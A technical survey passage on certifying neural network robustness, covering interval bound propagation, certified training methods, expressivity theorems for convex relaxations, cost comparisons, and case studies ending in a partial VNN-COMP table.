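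SABR's training bound is not sound, because it covers only the small box, and the attack may place that box where it misses the worst-case input. In the example with w = 1, both ReLUs are off at x1 = −0.9 and x2 = 0, so an attack that starts there has zero gradient and does not move. The small box then has x1 in [−1, −0.6], and the computed upper bound on s is 0, although s reaches 2 elsewhere in the permitted region.

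This doesn't endanger the final guarantee, because SABR uses the box only for training. Müller and colleagues then verify the trained network on the complete permitted region with MN-BaB, a relational verifier that combines branch and bound with multi-neuron constraints. At λ = 1, IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB certify similar shares of images, but as λ shrinks, IBP's share drops quickly, while MN-BaB's first rises and then falls.

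Mao and colleagues report results for both training methods on the same seven-layer CIFAR-10 architecture, using MN-BaB as the verifier. At 2/255, SABR raised clean accuracy from 67.93% to 79.24% and certified accuracy from 55.85% to 62.84%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 47.35% to 50.78%, with almost no change in certified accuracy.

### MTL-IBP: mixing two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, get a similar effect without a smaller box. Their method MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, uses the loss

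L = (1 − α) · (adversarial loss) + α · (certified loss)

The adversarial loss is the cross-entropy at the input found by an attack, and the certified loss is the IBP loss over the full region. The adversarial loss is never higher than the true worst-case loss and the certified loss is never lower, so the mixture can be above or below it and is not a sound bound either. De Palma and colleagues certify the trained networks with branch and bound, using β-CROWN's multipliers and adjustable slopes to bound each case.

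"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" calls a family of losses *expressive* if a single parameter moves it continuously from the adversarial loss to the certified loss, as λ does in SABR. With careful tuning, SABR, MTL-IBP and two other expressive losses performed about equally well, which suggests that the choice of mixture matters less than being able to adjust it. On CIFAR-10, the best values of MTL-IBP's parameter α were between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and near 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Larger perturbations need a larger α because branch and bound is less effective against them, so training has to do more to make the network easy to verify.

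De Palma and colleagues tested whether these results arise because the mixtures estimate the true worst-case loss better than IBP does. They used held-out images and approximated the true loss with 15 seconds of branch and bound per logit difference. The networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss were not the ones whose training loss matched this approximation most closely. The training losses that produced the better networks were too high at 2/255 and too low at 8/255.

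### The cost in clean accuracy

The main objection to certified training is that it produces worse classifiers. On a version of ImageNet with small images and 1,000 classes, Gowal and colleagues' IBP network misclassified 84.04% of unperturbed images, compared with 48.84% for a network trained normally. A network with such a high error rate may be useless in practice, even if it is easy to certify.

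Supporters of certified training can answer that the more accurate network offers no protection, since attacks at ε = 1/255 made the ordinary ImageNet network misclassify every test image. Adversarial training lowered the error under attack to 70.03%, below the IBP network's 90.88%, but Gowal and colleagues could not verify any useful guarantee for the adversarially trained network. They proved that attacks of this size cannot raise the IBP network's error above 93.87%. That bound is better than the 99.9% error of random guessing, but it guarantees correct classification for only about 6% of the images.

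A stronger reply is that much of the accuracy loss is avoidable. SABR's results at 2/255 support this, because clean and certified accuracy both rose. The evidence is weaker at 8/255, where only clean accuracy improved, and by much less.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that the usual comparisons don't measure this trade-off properly. Most papers report one configuration per method, often without stating whether it was tuned for clean accuracy, certified accuracy or both. Kaulen and colleagues instead use an automated search to look for each method's *Pareto front*, the set of configurations where improving one kind of accuracy would reduce the other. The search adjusts all the training settings together, guided by an incomplete verifier that takes little compute.

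The search often found configurations that beat published results on both clean and certified accuracy, so some of the accuracy loss in earlier work came from poor tuning. SABR generally did best when high clean accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy was. But Kaulen and colleagues found that recent progress was much smaller than published comparisons suggested, especially for larger perturbations. They still describe certified networks as generally far less accurate on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

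### Training networks for optimisation problems

Training for tight interval bounds is also useful where robustness isn't the goal. Engineers sometimes replace a complicated or unknown function with a neural network, called a *surrogate model*, and then use a solver to find the input with the best output. As in exact verification, loose interval bounds slow the search by adding yes-or-no variables. They also weaken the solver's constraints, which include the bounds.

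Tsay adds penalties to the ordinary prediction loss to make the solver's problem easier. One penalty is the average width of the hidden neurons' input intervals, which IBP computes at each training step. Another measures how far each neuron is from being stable. A neuron with the interval [−0.2, 3] adds 0.2 because raising its lower bound by that amount would make it stable, while a stable neuron adds nothing.

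A third penalty targets the solver's linear relaxation, in which the yes-or-no variables can take fractional values. For a ReLU with input 0 and bounds [−1, 1], the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0. With bounds [−0.2, 0.2], the largest allowed output is 0.1. Tsay solves the relaxation at selected training points and penalises the gap between the relaxation's value and the network's true output. One point per training batch can be enough. The gradient of this penalty omits the effect of the weights on the interval bounds, but adding the width penalty approximately accounts for it.

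In tests on standard benchmark functions and a planning problem under uncertainty, the penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with networks trained without any penalty, and the surrogates remained competitively accurate. Ordinary penalties on weight size can also narrow interval bounds, so the gain over common practice may be smaller.

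## What can be proved about boxes and about tighter relaxations

Interval bounds could be loose because of a limitation of boxes, a limitation of all convex relaxations, or a poor choice of network. Several theorems address this question. They concern whether, for a given function, there is a network that computes it exactly or approximately and also has tight bounds.

### Networks with almost exact interval bounds

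Many networks can compute the same function, and their IBP bounds can differ. Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0 and 0 for x ≥ 1, and falls in a straight line between them. Both of these networks compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. IBP gives bounds of [−1, 2] for the first network and [0, 1] for the second, which uses x only once.

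Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that a good choice always exists if a small error is acceptable. Let f be a continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval satisfies

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP interval ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

for every box in the region, where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. If the box is a single point, this reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, by which a neural network can come within δ of any continuous function.

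The proof builds the network as follows.

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs that is fine enough for f to change by at most δ/2 across a cell.
3. For each slice, find the blocks of grid cells on which f lies above the slice. For each block, build a "bump", a small network that equals 1 on the block and falls to 0 before the next grid line.
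4. Add up the bumps for each slice, clip the sum at 1 and multiply it by δ/2. Then add all the slices to the minimum of f.

Clipping keeps the interval bounds tight. If one bump is certain to equal 1 on the input box, the sum is at least 1, and clipping returns exactly 1 however loose the bounds on the other bumps are. IBP therefore finds that slices well below the range of f on the box are exactly full and slices well above it are exactly empty. A slice in the middle of the range varies from empty to full, so IBP loses no precision there. Only slices near l or u can cause an error, and there are at most two at each end, so neither bound is off by more than δ.

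Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], cut into five slices of height 0.8. On the box [−1, 1], the true range of f is [−2, 2] and IBP gives [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is below the maximum of f because IBP is sound for the network, which only approximates f. The error of 0.8 is within the permitted δ of 1.6.

The theorem also applies to trained networks, since they compute continuous functions. For any accurate network that a complete verifier can certify, another network exists that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify about as well. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find this second network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

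The architecture might have to be enormous, however. For images with 784 pixels, a grid with only two cells per pixel has 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Much smaller networks may exist for particular functions, but the theorem doesn't provide them.

### Why such networks are hard to find

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations. The proof requires an activation that can be used to build an increasing function that levels off on both sides. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise so steep that the function is nearly a step, and steps can be combined into bumps.

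Their construction also grows exponentially, and they prove that no efficient one exists. The reason is that networks of steps can evaluate logical formulas. If X and Y are 0 or 1, then

- "not X" is 1 − X;
- "X and Y" is step(X + Y − 1.5);
- "X or Y" is step(X + Y − 0.5).

A network built this way outputs 1 for some input if the formula can be satisfied, and always outputs 0 if it can't. Approximating the network's maximum with an error below 1/2 is therefore enough to tell whether the formula can be satisfied. If an error of 1/2 or more is allowed, the problem is trivial, because 1/2 is always a good enough answer. Wang and colleagues show that for any smaller error, approximating the range of a network is strictly harder than an NP-complete problem, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

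No fast method can turn every network into a nearly equivalent one with nearly exact IBP bounds, because running IBP once on the new network would then solve this hard problem. This holds even if the original network is robust. The same argument applies to any other domain that is fast to compute.

This is a worst-case result about converting arbitrary networks. Training is easier because it only has to find some network that works on the data at one perturbation size. It sometimes succeeds, as with the IBP-trained digit classifiers in the previous section, for which an exact solver certified little more than IBP did.

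### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

The network described earlier classifies −2 and 2 as negative and 0 as positive. It is robust for every radius below 1, but IBP certifies it only for radii below 0.5. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that no ReLU network has IBP proofs for these three points at every radius below 1.

Suppose such a network f existed. It would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. The proof then uses the fact that if a ReLU network has the same value at two points, its IBP bounds on some smaller interval strictly between them include that value. So the IBP bounds on some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) include 0, and IBP can't prove that f is positive there, which contradicts the assumption.

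The absolute value, written as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows where the general fact comes from. At x = −1 and x = 1, the two ReLUs return (0, 1) and (1, 0), and each pair sums to 1. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), also sums to 1. No input produces this midpoint, but it is a corner of the box that IBP computes for x in [−0.5, 0.5]. IBP therefore gives an upper bound of 1 on that interval, although |x| never exceeds 0.5 there.

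Mirman and colleagues prove the general case one operation at a time. An addition can map two different pairs of numbers to the same sum, and the midpoint of those pairs has that sum too. A ReLU can map two different negative numbers to 0, and their midpoint is negative, so it maps to 0 as well. The proof then works backwards through the network to find a strictly smaller input box from which IBP reaches the midpoint.

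The theorem extends to other bounded activations that never decrease, but not to activations such as |x|. In preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that switching to activations like |x| did not make networks easier to train or certify.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

Choosing a better network for the three points shows how both theorems can be true. Let S(z) be a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from −g to g, for a small positive g:

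S(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z + g)/(2g))

IBP is exact for S because z appears only once. The network

f(x) = −1 + 2·S(x + 1) − 2·S(x − 1)

jumps up around −1 and down around 1. It classifies the three points correctly for every radius below 1, and working through the bounds shows that IBP certifies it for every radius below 1 − g/2. That is 0.95 for g = 0.1 and 0.995 for g = 0.01. Each radius below 1 therefore has a network that IBP can certify, but no single network works for all of them.

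The positive theorem always allows an error of δ. Near x = −1 and x = 1, a robust classifier's output is close to 0, so even a tiny error can make the proof fail. Requiring proofs at every radius below 1 therefore allows no error.

Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as explaining the low accuracy of certified networks. This is more than the theorem supports, because benchmarks fix one radius ε. If all inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, some continuous function classifies every permitted region correctly with a positive margin, so the positive theorem provides a network that IBP can certify. The accuracy gap on such a benchmark must then come from the networks' size, their training, or how well they generalise to new images.

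### The limit for one hidden layer

For networks with a single hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit that doesn't depend on radii close to 1. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. For any α between 0 and 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer has IBP proofs of radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That means 9 or more points for α = 0.5 and 25 or more for α = 0.1.

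Networks with one hidden layer can classify these points robustly, but their interval bounds can't be tight. Suppose the output zigzags between 1 and −1 with slopes that alternate between 1 and −1. Each turn then needs a ReLU that changes the slope by 2. If every ReLU switches on as the input increases, about k of them are on at the k-th point. Their slopes mostly cancel in the true output, but IBP adds their absolute values, which total about 2k. For an input interval of radius α, the IBP radius is about 2kα, while the output is only 1 away from zero. Having some ReLUs switch on as the input decreases moves part of the slack to the other end of the line without removing it.

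A second hidden layer can cut off the accumulated slack, as the outer ReLU in S does. One hidden layer is enough for classical universal approximation, so requiring tight intervals restricts what a given architecture can do.

### Computers with finite precision

These theorems assume exact real numbers. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues prove that the limit on exactness disappears for networks that compute with floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use. For any target function rounded to floating-point values, there is a network whose interval bounds are exact on every box in [−1, 1]^d.

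This is consistent with the three-point theorem because a computer has only finitely many inputs in that region, so the network has to be right on only finitely many boxes. Its output can also jump from positive to negative between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, so it doesn't have to pass through zero between two classes. Hwang and colleagues show that their result holds even without activation functions, because rounding errors make an affine layer not quite affine. Like the earlier theorem, theirs proves that a network exists but doesn't show how training could find it.

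### Which functions each relaxation can bound exactly

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares boxes with tighter relaxations on continuous piecewise linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. The standard is strict: a network must compute the given function exactly, and its bounds must equal the true range on every input box.

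In the table, "yes" means that every function in the class has such a network, and "no" means that at least one function has none. A function is convex if its graph never bends downwards.

| Relaxation | Number of inputs | All functions | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| DeepPoly, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | 1 | open | yes | yes | yes |
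| Triangle | 1 | open | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer at once | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | 2 or more | no | no | no | no |

A sum of ramps like S can represent every increasing function of one input. Each ramp is smallest at the left end of an interval and largest at the right end, so IBP gets the exact range by adding the ramps' bounds.

The absolute value is convex but not monotone, and the three-point argument shows that no network makes IBP exact for it. For x in [−1, 1], IBP bounds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) by [0, 1] each, so it bounds their sum by [0, 2]. A zonotope writes the two ReLUs as

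ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25·e1

ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25·e2

The x terms cancel and the sum lies in [0, 1], which is its exact range. Linear bounds give the same interval because the upper lines 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5 add up to 1.

Being exact on every box is harder, as an off-centre interval shows.

| Method | \|x\| for x in [−1, 1] | \|x\| for x in [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
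| DeepZ | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 3] |
| CROWN, slope chosen by area | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] |
| DeepPoly, lower slope always 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 3] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 3] |

On [−1, 3], CROWN's usual rule sets the lower slope to 1 for ReLU(x) and 0 for ReLU(−x), so its lower bound is x, which has a minimum of −1. The "yes" entries for DeepPoly therefore apply to a version with a fixed slope, not to the rule tools normally use.

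The triangle relaxation has no more "yes" entries than DeepPoly for functions of one input, but it is exact for more networks. For example, when the absolute value is written as −x + 2·ReLU(x) on the interval [−1, 1], DeepPoly with slope 0 gives the bounds [−1, 1], while the triangle gives the exact bounds [0, 1]. A convex function with k bends can be written as a linear term plus one ReLU per bend, each opening to the left or to the right. This gives 2^k networks, or 1,024 for ten bends, and the triangle is exact for all of them. DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact only for the one in which every ReLU opens away from the function's minimum. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with a tighter relaxation would therefore have more good networks to choose from, provided the optimiser could find them.

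### The maximum of two numbers

With two inputs, even the triangle fails on very simple functions. Take

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

for x and y in [0, 1], the function that an earlier section used as an example for slanted input cuts. The true range is [0, 1], and IBP gives [0, 2]. With the triangle, the upper bound on the output is

0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes the maximum with exact triangle bounds on every box, so rewriting the network can't replace the slanted cuts.

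The proof zooms in on a point on the diagonal x = y. A finite network divides its input space into finitely many regions on which it is linear. A small enough square around a suitable point therefore contains no boundary between regions except the diagonal itself. On this square, every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly where x = y. All the layers can then be collapsed, without loosening the triangle bounds, into a single expression:

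b + w1·x + w2·y + α·ReLU(x − y)

Matching the maximum forces this to be y + ReLU(x − y), which has already failed.

The maximum of x and y never decreases in either variable, so its exact range over a box can be found directly by evaluating it where both are smallest and where both are largest. The row of "no" entries rules out perfect bounds, but good ones are still possible. On a square with sides of length t, the upper bound of y + ReLU(x − y) is too high by t/2, so the error shrinks with the box. By the universal approximation theorem, there is also another network that approximates the maximum as closely as desired and has IBP bounds accurate to within any chosen δ.

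### The single-neuron barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex set for one ReLU, so methods that enclose each ReLU separately cannot give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses all the triangles, provided the program has equally tight input ranges for the ReLUs. This limit is called the *single-neuron convex barrier*.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* measures how much this limit matters. Its experiments used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the linear program exactly for MNIST and CIFAR networks, some trained normally and some trained for robustness. The exact solutions barely narrowed the gap between what the fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. For these networks, better slopes or a better solver would have gained little as long as each ReLU was relaxed separately to a triangle. Some of the remaining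 gap may come from perturbations that the attacks missed, so the experiments don't show how much a perfect verifier would gain.

However, the barrier depends on how a relaxation describes each neuron. The triangle relaxation relates a ReLU's output only to the weighted sum it receives. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates the output to each input in that sum, which gives a tighter convex set without treating several neurons jointly.

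In the maximum example, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 imply that ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y gives an upper bound of exactly 1. The same idea solves the two-neuron network from the first section, for which the triangles only give s ≤ 3. Since x1 is at most 1,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

and adding these gives s ≤ 2, the true maximum. In the experiments of *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, a fast algorithm based on such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method limited to triangles.

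### Joint constraints are incomplete too

Multi-neuron relaxations can also get past this barrier, but it was unclear whether enough computing power would make them exact. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that it would not. The paper studies the tightest relaxation that works one layer at a time, which computes the exact convex hull of a layer's input-output pairs over the set it receives. This takes too much computation for any real tool to do on a large network.

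Their counterexample needs only six ReLUs. For x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], let

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

and let the output be |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, with two ReLUs for each absolute value.

If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either is 0, its absolute-value term contributes 1, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

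The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both possible. Any convex set that contains them also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. The constraints on later layers can't exclude this point, because they have to allow every point the earlier layers allow. The computed lower bound is therefore at most 0. IBP also gives a lower bound of 0 here, so even the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation doesn't improve on the IBP lower bound.

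Multiplying the output weights by a large number can make the error arbitrarily large. This scaling alone wouldn't matter for many properties, because the true minimum grows too. But Mao and colleagues show that the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true values.

Relaxations that cover several layers at once can link the first ReLUs to the last ones and exclude the point (1, 1). Mao and colleagues prevent this by inserting extra layers that pass u1 and u2 on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no group of consecutive layers contains both halves of the original network, even if each group may cover 99% of all the layers. Only a relaxation that covers the whole network at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks.

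A verifier could delete layers that do nothing, so the padded networks aren't a problem in practice. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't predict how large the error will be on a trained network.

### Two ways to regain completeness

One remedy is to add neurons that leave the function unchanged on the input region. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent on a given region for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum. The output of the counterexample ranges over [1, 2], so the new network returns

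2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(output − 1))

Clipping isn't a practical method because it requires knowing the exact output bounds in advance. It is also weak evidence for joint constraints because it works for boxes too. IBP bounds the original output by [0, 4] and the clipped output by exactly [1, 2]. This is consistent with the impossibility result for the maximum, which applies to a network that must be exact on every box, because a clipped network is built for only one region.

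The maximum of x and y is better evidence, because a relaxation that treats x − y and y together can add the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y and bound the ordinary network y + ReLU(x − y) exactly. Corresponding constraints give exact bounds on all other boxes, whereas no network for the maximum can be bounded exactly on every box with the triangle relaxation. The result extends to the maximum of many numbers by taking the maximum of two at a time. The k-ReLU method doesn't improve the bounds here, because it groups only unstable ReLUs and this network has just one.

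The other remedy is to divide the inputs. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any part of the input region that remains a single convex shape with flat sides after every layer. For the lower bound of the counterexample, three cases are enough:

- u1 is 0, so the output is at least 1.
- u2 is 0, so the output is at least 1.
- Both first-layer ReLUs are on, so u1 + u2 ≤ 1 and the output is at least 2 − (u1 + u2), which is at least 1.

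To guarantee exact bounds, branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation may have to continue until no unstable ReLU is left. With the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, it can sometimes stop earlier. Mao and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of cases is never higher with this relaxation, and they give an example where it is exponentially lower than with DeepPoly. For the maximum of d numbers, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs only one case.

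This comparison counts cases but doesn't measure the time spent on each. Mao and colleagues leave it to future work to find a practical algorithm for dividing the inputs. A verifier that only has to prove a property can stop long before its bounds are exact, so it may need far fewer cases in practice than the worst-case number for either kind of relaxation.

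## How much relational methods gain on the same network, and what they cost

The theorems in the previous section leave the choice of network open, but anyone certifying an existing network can only change the bounding method. The relevant comparison is therefore between methods on the same network and inputs.

### Counting the work

This section measures computation in ordinary runs of the network. By the count in the first section, IBP takes about as much computation as two runs when it uses centres and radii, or four when it uses lower and upper bounds, regardless of the network's size.

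The amount of computation relational methods need depends on the network. The estimates below count multiplications for a fully connected digit classifier with 784 inputs, five hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs, assuming that 20 ReLUs in each layer are unstable.

| Method | Cost in ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| IBP, centres and radii | 2 |
| IBP, lower and upper bounds | 4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 22 |
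| Zonotope | 290 |
| CROWN | 650 |
| α-CROWN, 20 gradient steps | at least 13,000 |

A zonotope takes more computation and memory as the number of noise symbols grows, and most of the symbols here come from the inputs. After the last hidden layer, this zonotope stores 885 numbers per neuron. With five inputs instead of 784, it would need fewer than 60 runs. CROWN takes more computation as the number of neurons grows, because each neuron needs its own back-substitution.

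Running times differ by less than these counts do, because a graphics processor works on many rows or columns at once. With the computation needed for one CROWN bound, IBP could bound about 320 smaller boxes, enough to halve the ranges of only eight of the 784 inputs.

### Affine and doubleton arithmetic against IBP

Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, compare IBP with affine arithmetic, the calculation behind zonotopes, and with *doubleton arithmetic*, which comes from software for enclosing the solutions of differential equations. A doubleton is a set of points

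x + C·r + Q·q

where r and q each range over a box. The term C·r records how the neurons depend on the inputs, and Q·q collects the approximation errors. Affine arithmetic adds a noise symbol for every unstable ReLU. Doubleton arithmetic instead fits the old and new errors into one box per layer, after choosing coordinates in which that box fits them closely. Both methods are exact for affine layers.

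Krukowski and colleagues show what IBP loses on such layers by calculating its bounds for a sequence of random rotations. In n dimensions, each rotation makes the IBP box about 0.8·√n times as wide. The smallest box around the true set grows by that factor only once, however many rotations follow. With 100 neurons per layer, the factor is about 8, so after five layers the IBP box is about 4,000 times as wide as the smallest box.

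They then tested real networks: the three convolutional architectures of Gowal and colleagues, and a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons for 8 × 8 images of digits. They blended images from different classes to get inputs near a decision boundary, and for each input they recorded the widest interval among the output probabilities. For reference, they also ran the network on 1,000 random points from the input box and computed the smallest box containing the outputs. The true range contains this reference box and lies within any sound bound.

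On networks with ordinary training, IBP's intervals reached a width of 1 at fairly small perturbations, so they showed only that a probability lies between 0 and 1. Affine arithmetic still gave useful bounds at large perturbations, and its widths were close to the reference on the medium and large MNIST networks. Doubleton arithmetic gave almost the same widths but took far longer, because its running time grows with the cube of the largest hidden layer's size. It was too slow even for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

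IBP training should shrink this gap, because it leaves less cancellation for a relational method to recover. In the experiments, affine arithmetic was still clearly better than IBP at a training radius of 0.01, but on the 8 × 8 digits its advantage shrank as the training radius grew. This fits earlier results, in which Szász and Bánhelyi found that symbolic bounds gained a lot on ordinarily trained networks, and Gowal and colleagues found that even an exact solver usually gained little on IBP-trained ones.

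The study has three weaknesses. Krukowski and colleagues plot the interval widths on a logarithmic scale. They give no running times, saying only that affine arithmetic is orders of magnitude faster than doubleton arithmetic on large networks. They also don't report how many input boxes each method certifies. Many boxes near a decision boundary contain points of two classes, and no method can certify those, however narrow its intervals are.

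The third weakness puts affine arithmetic at a disadvantage. For an unstable ReLU, the setting they recommend gives a slope of λ², while DeepZ uses λ = u/(u − l). For an input in [−1, 1], the resulting error range is 0.75 wide, compared with 0.5 for DeepZ. On the two-neuron network, this rule gives an upper bound of 3.5 on s, compared with 3 for DeepZ and 4 for IBP. A better rule might therefore have widened the gap between affine arithmetic and IBP.

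### A decoder for images sent by radio

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* counts proofs. In its system, one network turns an image into radio symbols, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the symbols it receives. The goal is to bound the decoder's average pixel error when noise and a rotation of the signal's phase disturb the symbols. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. The comparison is unusually well controlled because one software library runs IBP, DeepPoly and α-CROWN on the same decoders.

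The main test uses the largest decoder (143,400 parameters) and phase errors of up to 10 degrees. Ten images, five noise levels and seven error limits give 350 queries for each way of describing the inputs.

| Training | Description of the phase error | IBP | DeepPoly | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a separate interval for each symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | one shared rotation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
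| Lipschitz | a separate interval for each symbol | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Lipschitz | one shared rotation | 0 | 192 | 192 |

Lipschitz training penalises the product of the layers' *spectral norms*, the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. For this decoder, it lowered the product from 215.6 to 25.5 but also reduced image quality somewhat. DeepPoly's bounds became useful, but IBP's did not. The rotations in the previous study suggest why. A rotation has a spectral norm of 1, so a network can have the smallest penalty possible while preserving the signal's size and still lose a factor of 8 in precision per layer under IBP. A small spectral norm limits how far the true outputs can move, but it doesn't stop positive and negative routes from cancelling, which IBP can't account for.

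The jump from 19 to 192 comes from a relation between the inputs. The same phase error rotates every symbol, so the verifier can take the rotation as its input and add a layer that applies it to all the symbols. If two symbols both equal 1, their imaginary parts stay equal after a rotation of up to 10 degrees, but separate intervals would allow them to differ by up to 0.35. IBP cannot benefit from the added layer, because it replaces the rotated symbols with separate intervals immediately after that layer.

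Part of IBP's failure may come from writing |r| as ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r) in the formula for the pixel error. As the previous section showed, IBP's upper bound on this sum can be twice the true maximum. Computing the absolute value in one step would avoid this loss of precision, but it could at most halve IBP's bound, so it might not have produced any proofs.

DeepPoly took about 0.10 seconds per query and α-CROWN about 0.11. The times are similar because α-CROWN stops once it has a proof, and its first pass, which is equivalent to DeepPoly, was enough for every query it proved. Adjusting the slopes therefore proved no additional queries at these error limits.

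Without Lipschitz training, DeepPoly's bounds depended heavily on the size of the decoder. With no phase error, its bound on the error of the smallest decoder (7,700 parameters) fell from 1.23 at the highest noise level to 0.10 at the lowest. For the largest decoder, the bound stayed above 1 at every noise level. Linear bounds therefore also stop being useful on ordinarily trained networks, though later than intervals do. When they work, they can be fairly tight. In a test with real radios and the Lipschitz-trained decoder, the worst error observed for each image was between 38% and 65% of the certified bound.

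### The price of precision among relational methods

*Quantization* stores a network's weights and activations as integers with few bits so that it can run on small devices. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds how far the quantized network's output can stray from the original's. It compares ordinary zonotopes, zonotopes with constraints, and the symbolic method of the existing tool QEBVerif, which tracks the difference between the two networks. The paper has no IBP baseline, so its results show only how precision and time vary among relational methods.

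The tests cover ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits, at five perturbation radii around a single input. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the output difference, and the average time.

| Radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 0.023 | 7.7 (1 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 0.051 | 175.0 (3 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
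| 0.074 | 512.2 (1 ms) | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
| 0.102 | 1,108.4 (3 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

The ordinary zonotope is very fast here because the networks are small, with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Adding constraints narrows its bounds by 36% to 39% at every radius but takes roughly 90 to 540 times as long, because each bound then requires solving a linear program. The time differences between the zonotopes and QEBVerif are also partly due to different software.

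Which method is tightest depends on the radius and the number of bits. On average, both kinds of zonotope give tighter bounds than QEBVerif at the two smallest radii and looser bounds at the three largest. At a radius of 0.023, the constrained zonotope's bounds are 5.1 wide with 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif, but with 10 bits QEBVerif's bounds are slightly tighter.

The zonotopes fall behind at large radii because Debbas and colleagues propagate a separate zonotope through each network and subtract only at the end. At a radius of 0.074, changing the number of bits changed the zonotope widths by less than 0.3%, so quantization contributes almost nothing to them. Giving both networks the same input symbols also barely changed the average width. Most of the width must then come from the errors that the analysis adds at unstable neurons, which are separate for each network and so cannot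 cancel. Differential zonotopes, described earlier, address this by tracking the difference through every layer.

### What a competition ranking can show

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. Teams choose among cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The table lists the tools whose rankings are most informative about the choice of domain. The *star sets* in the table are closely related to constrained zonotopes.

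| Place | Tool | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with adjustable slopes, cutting planes, case splitting |
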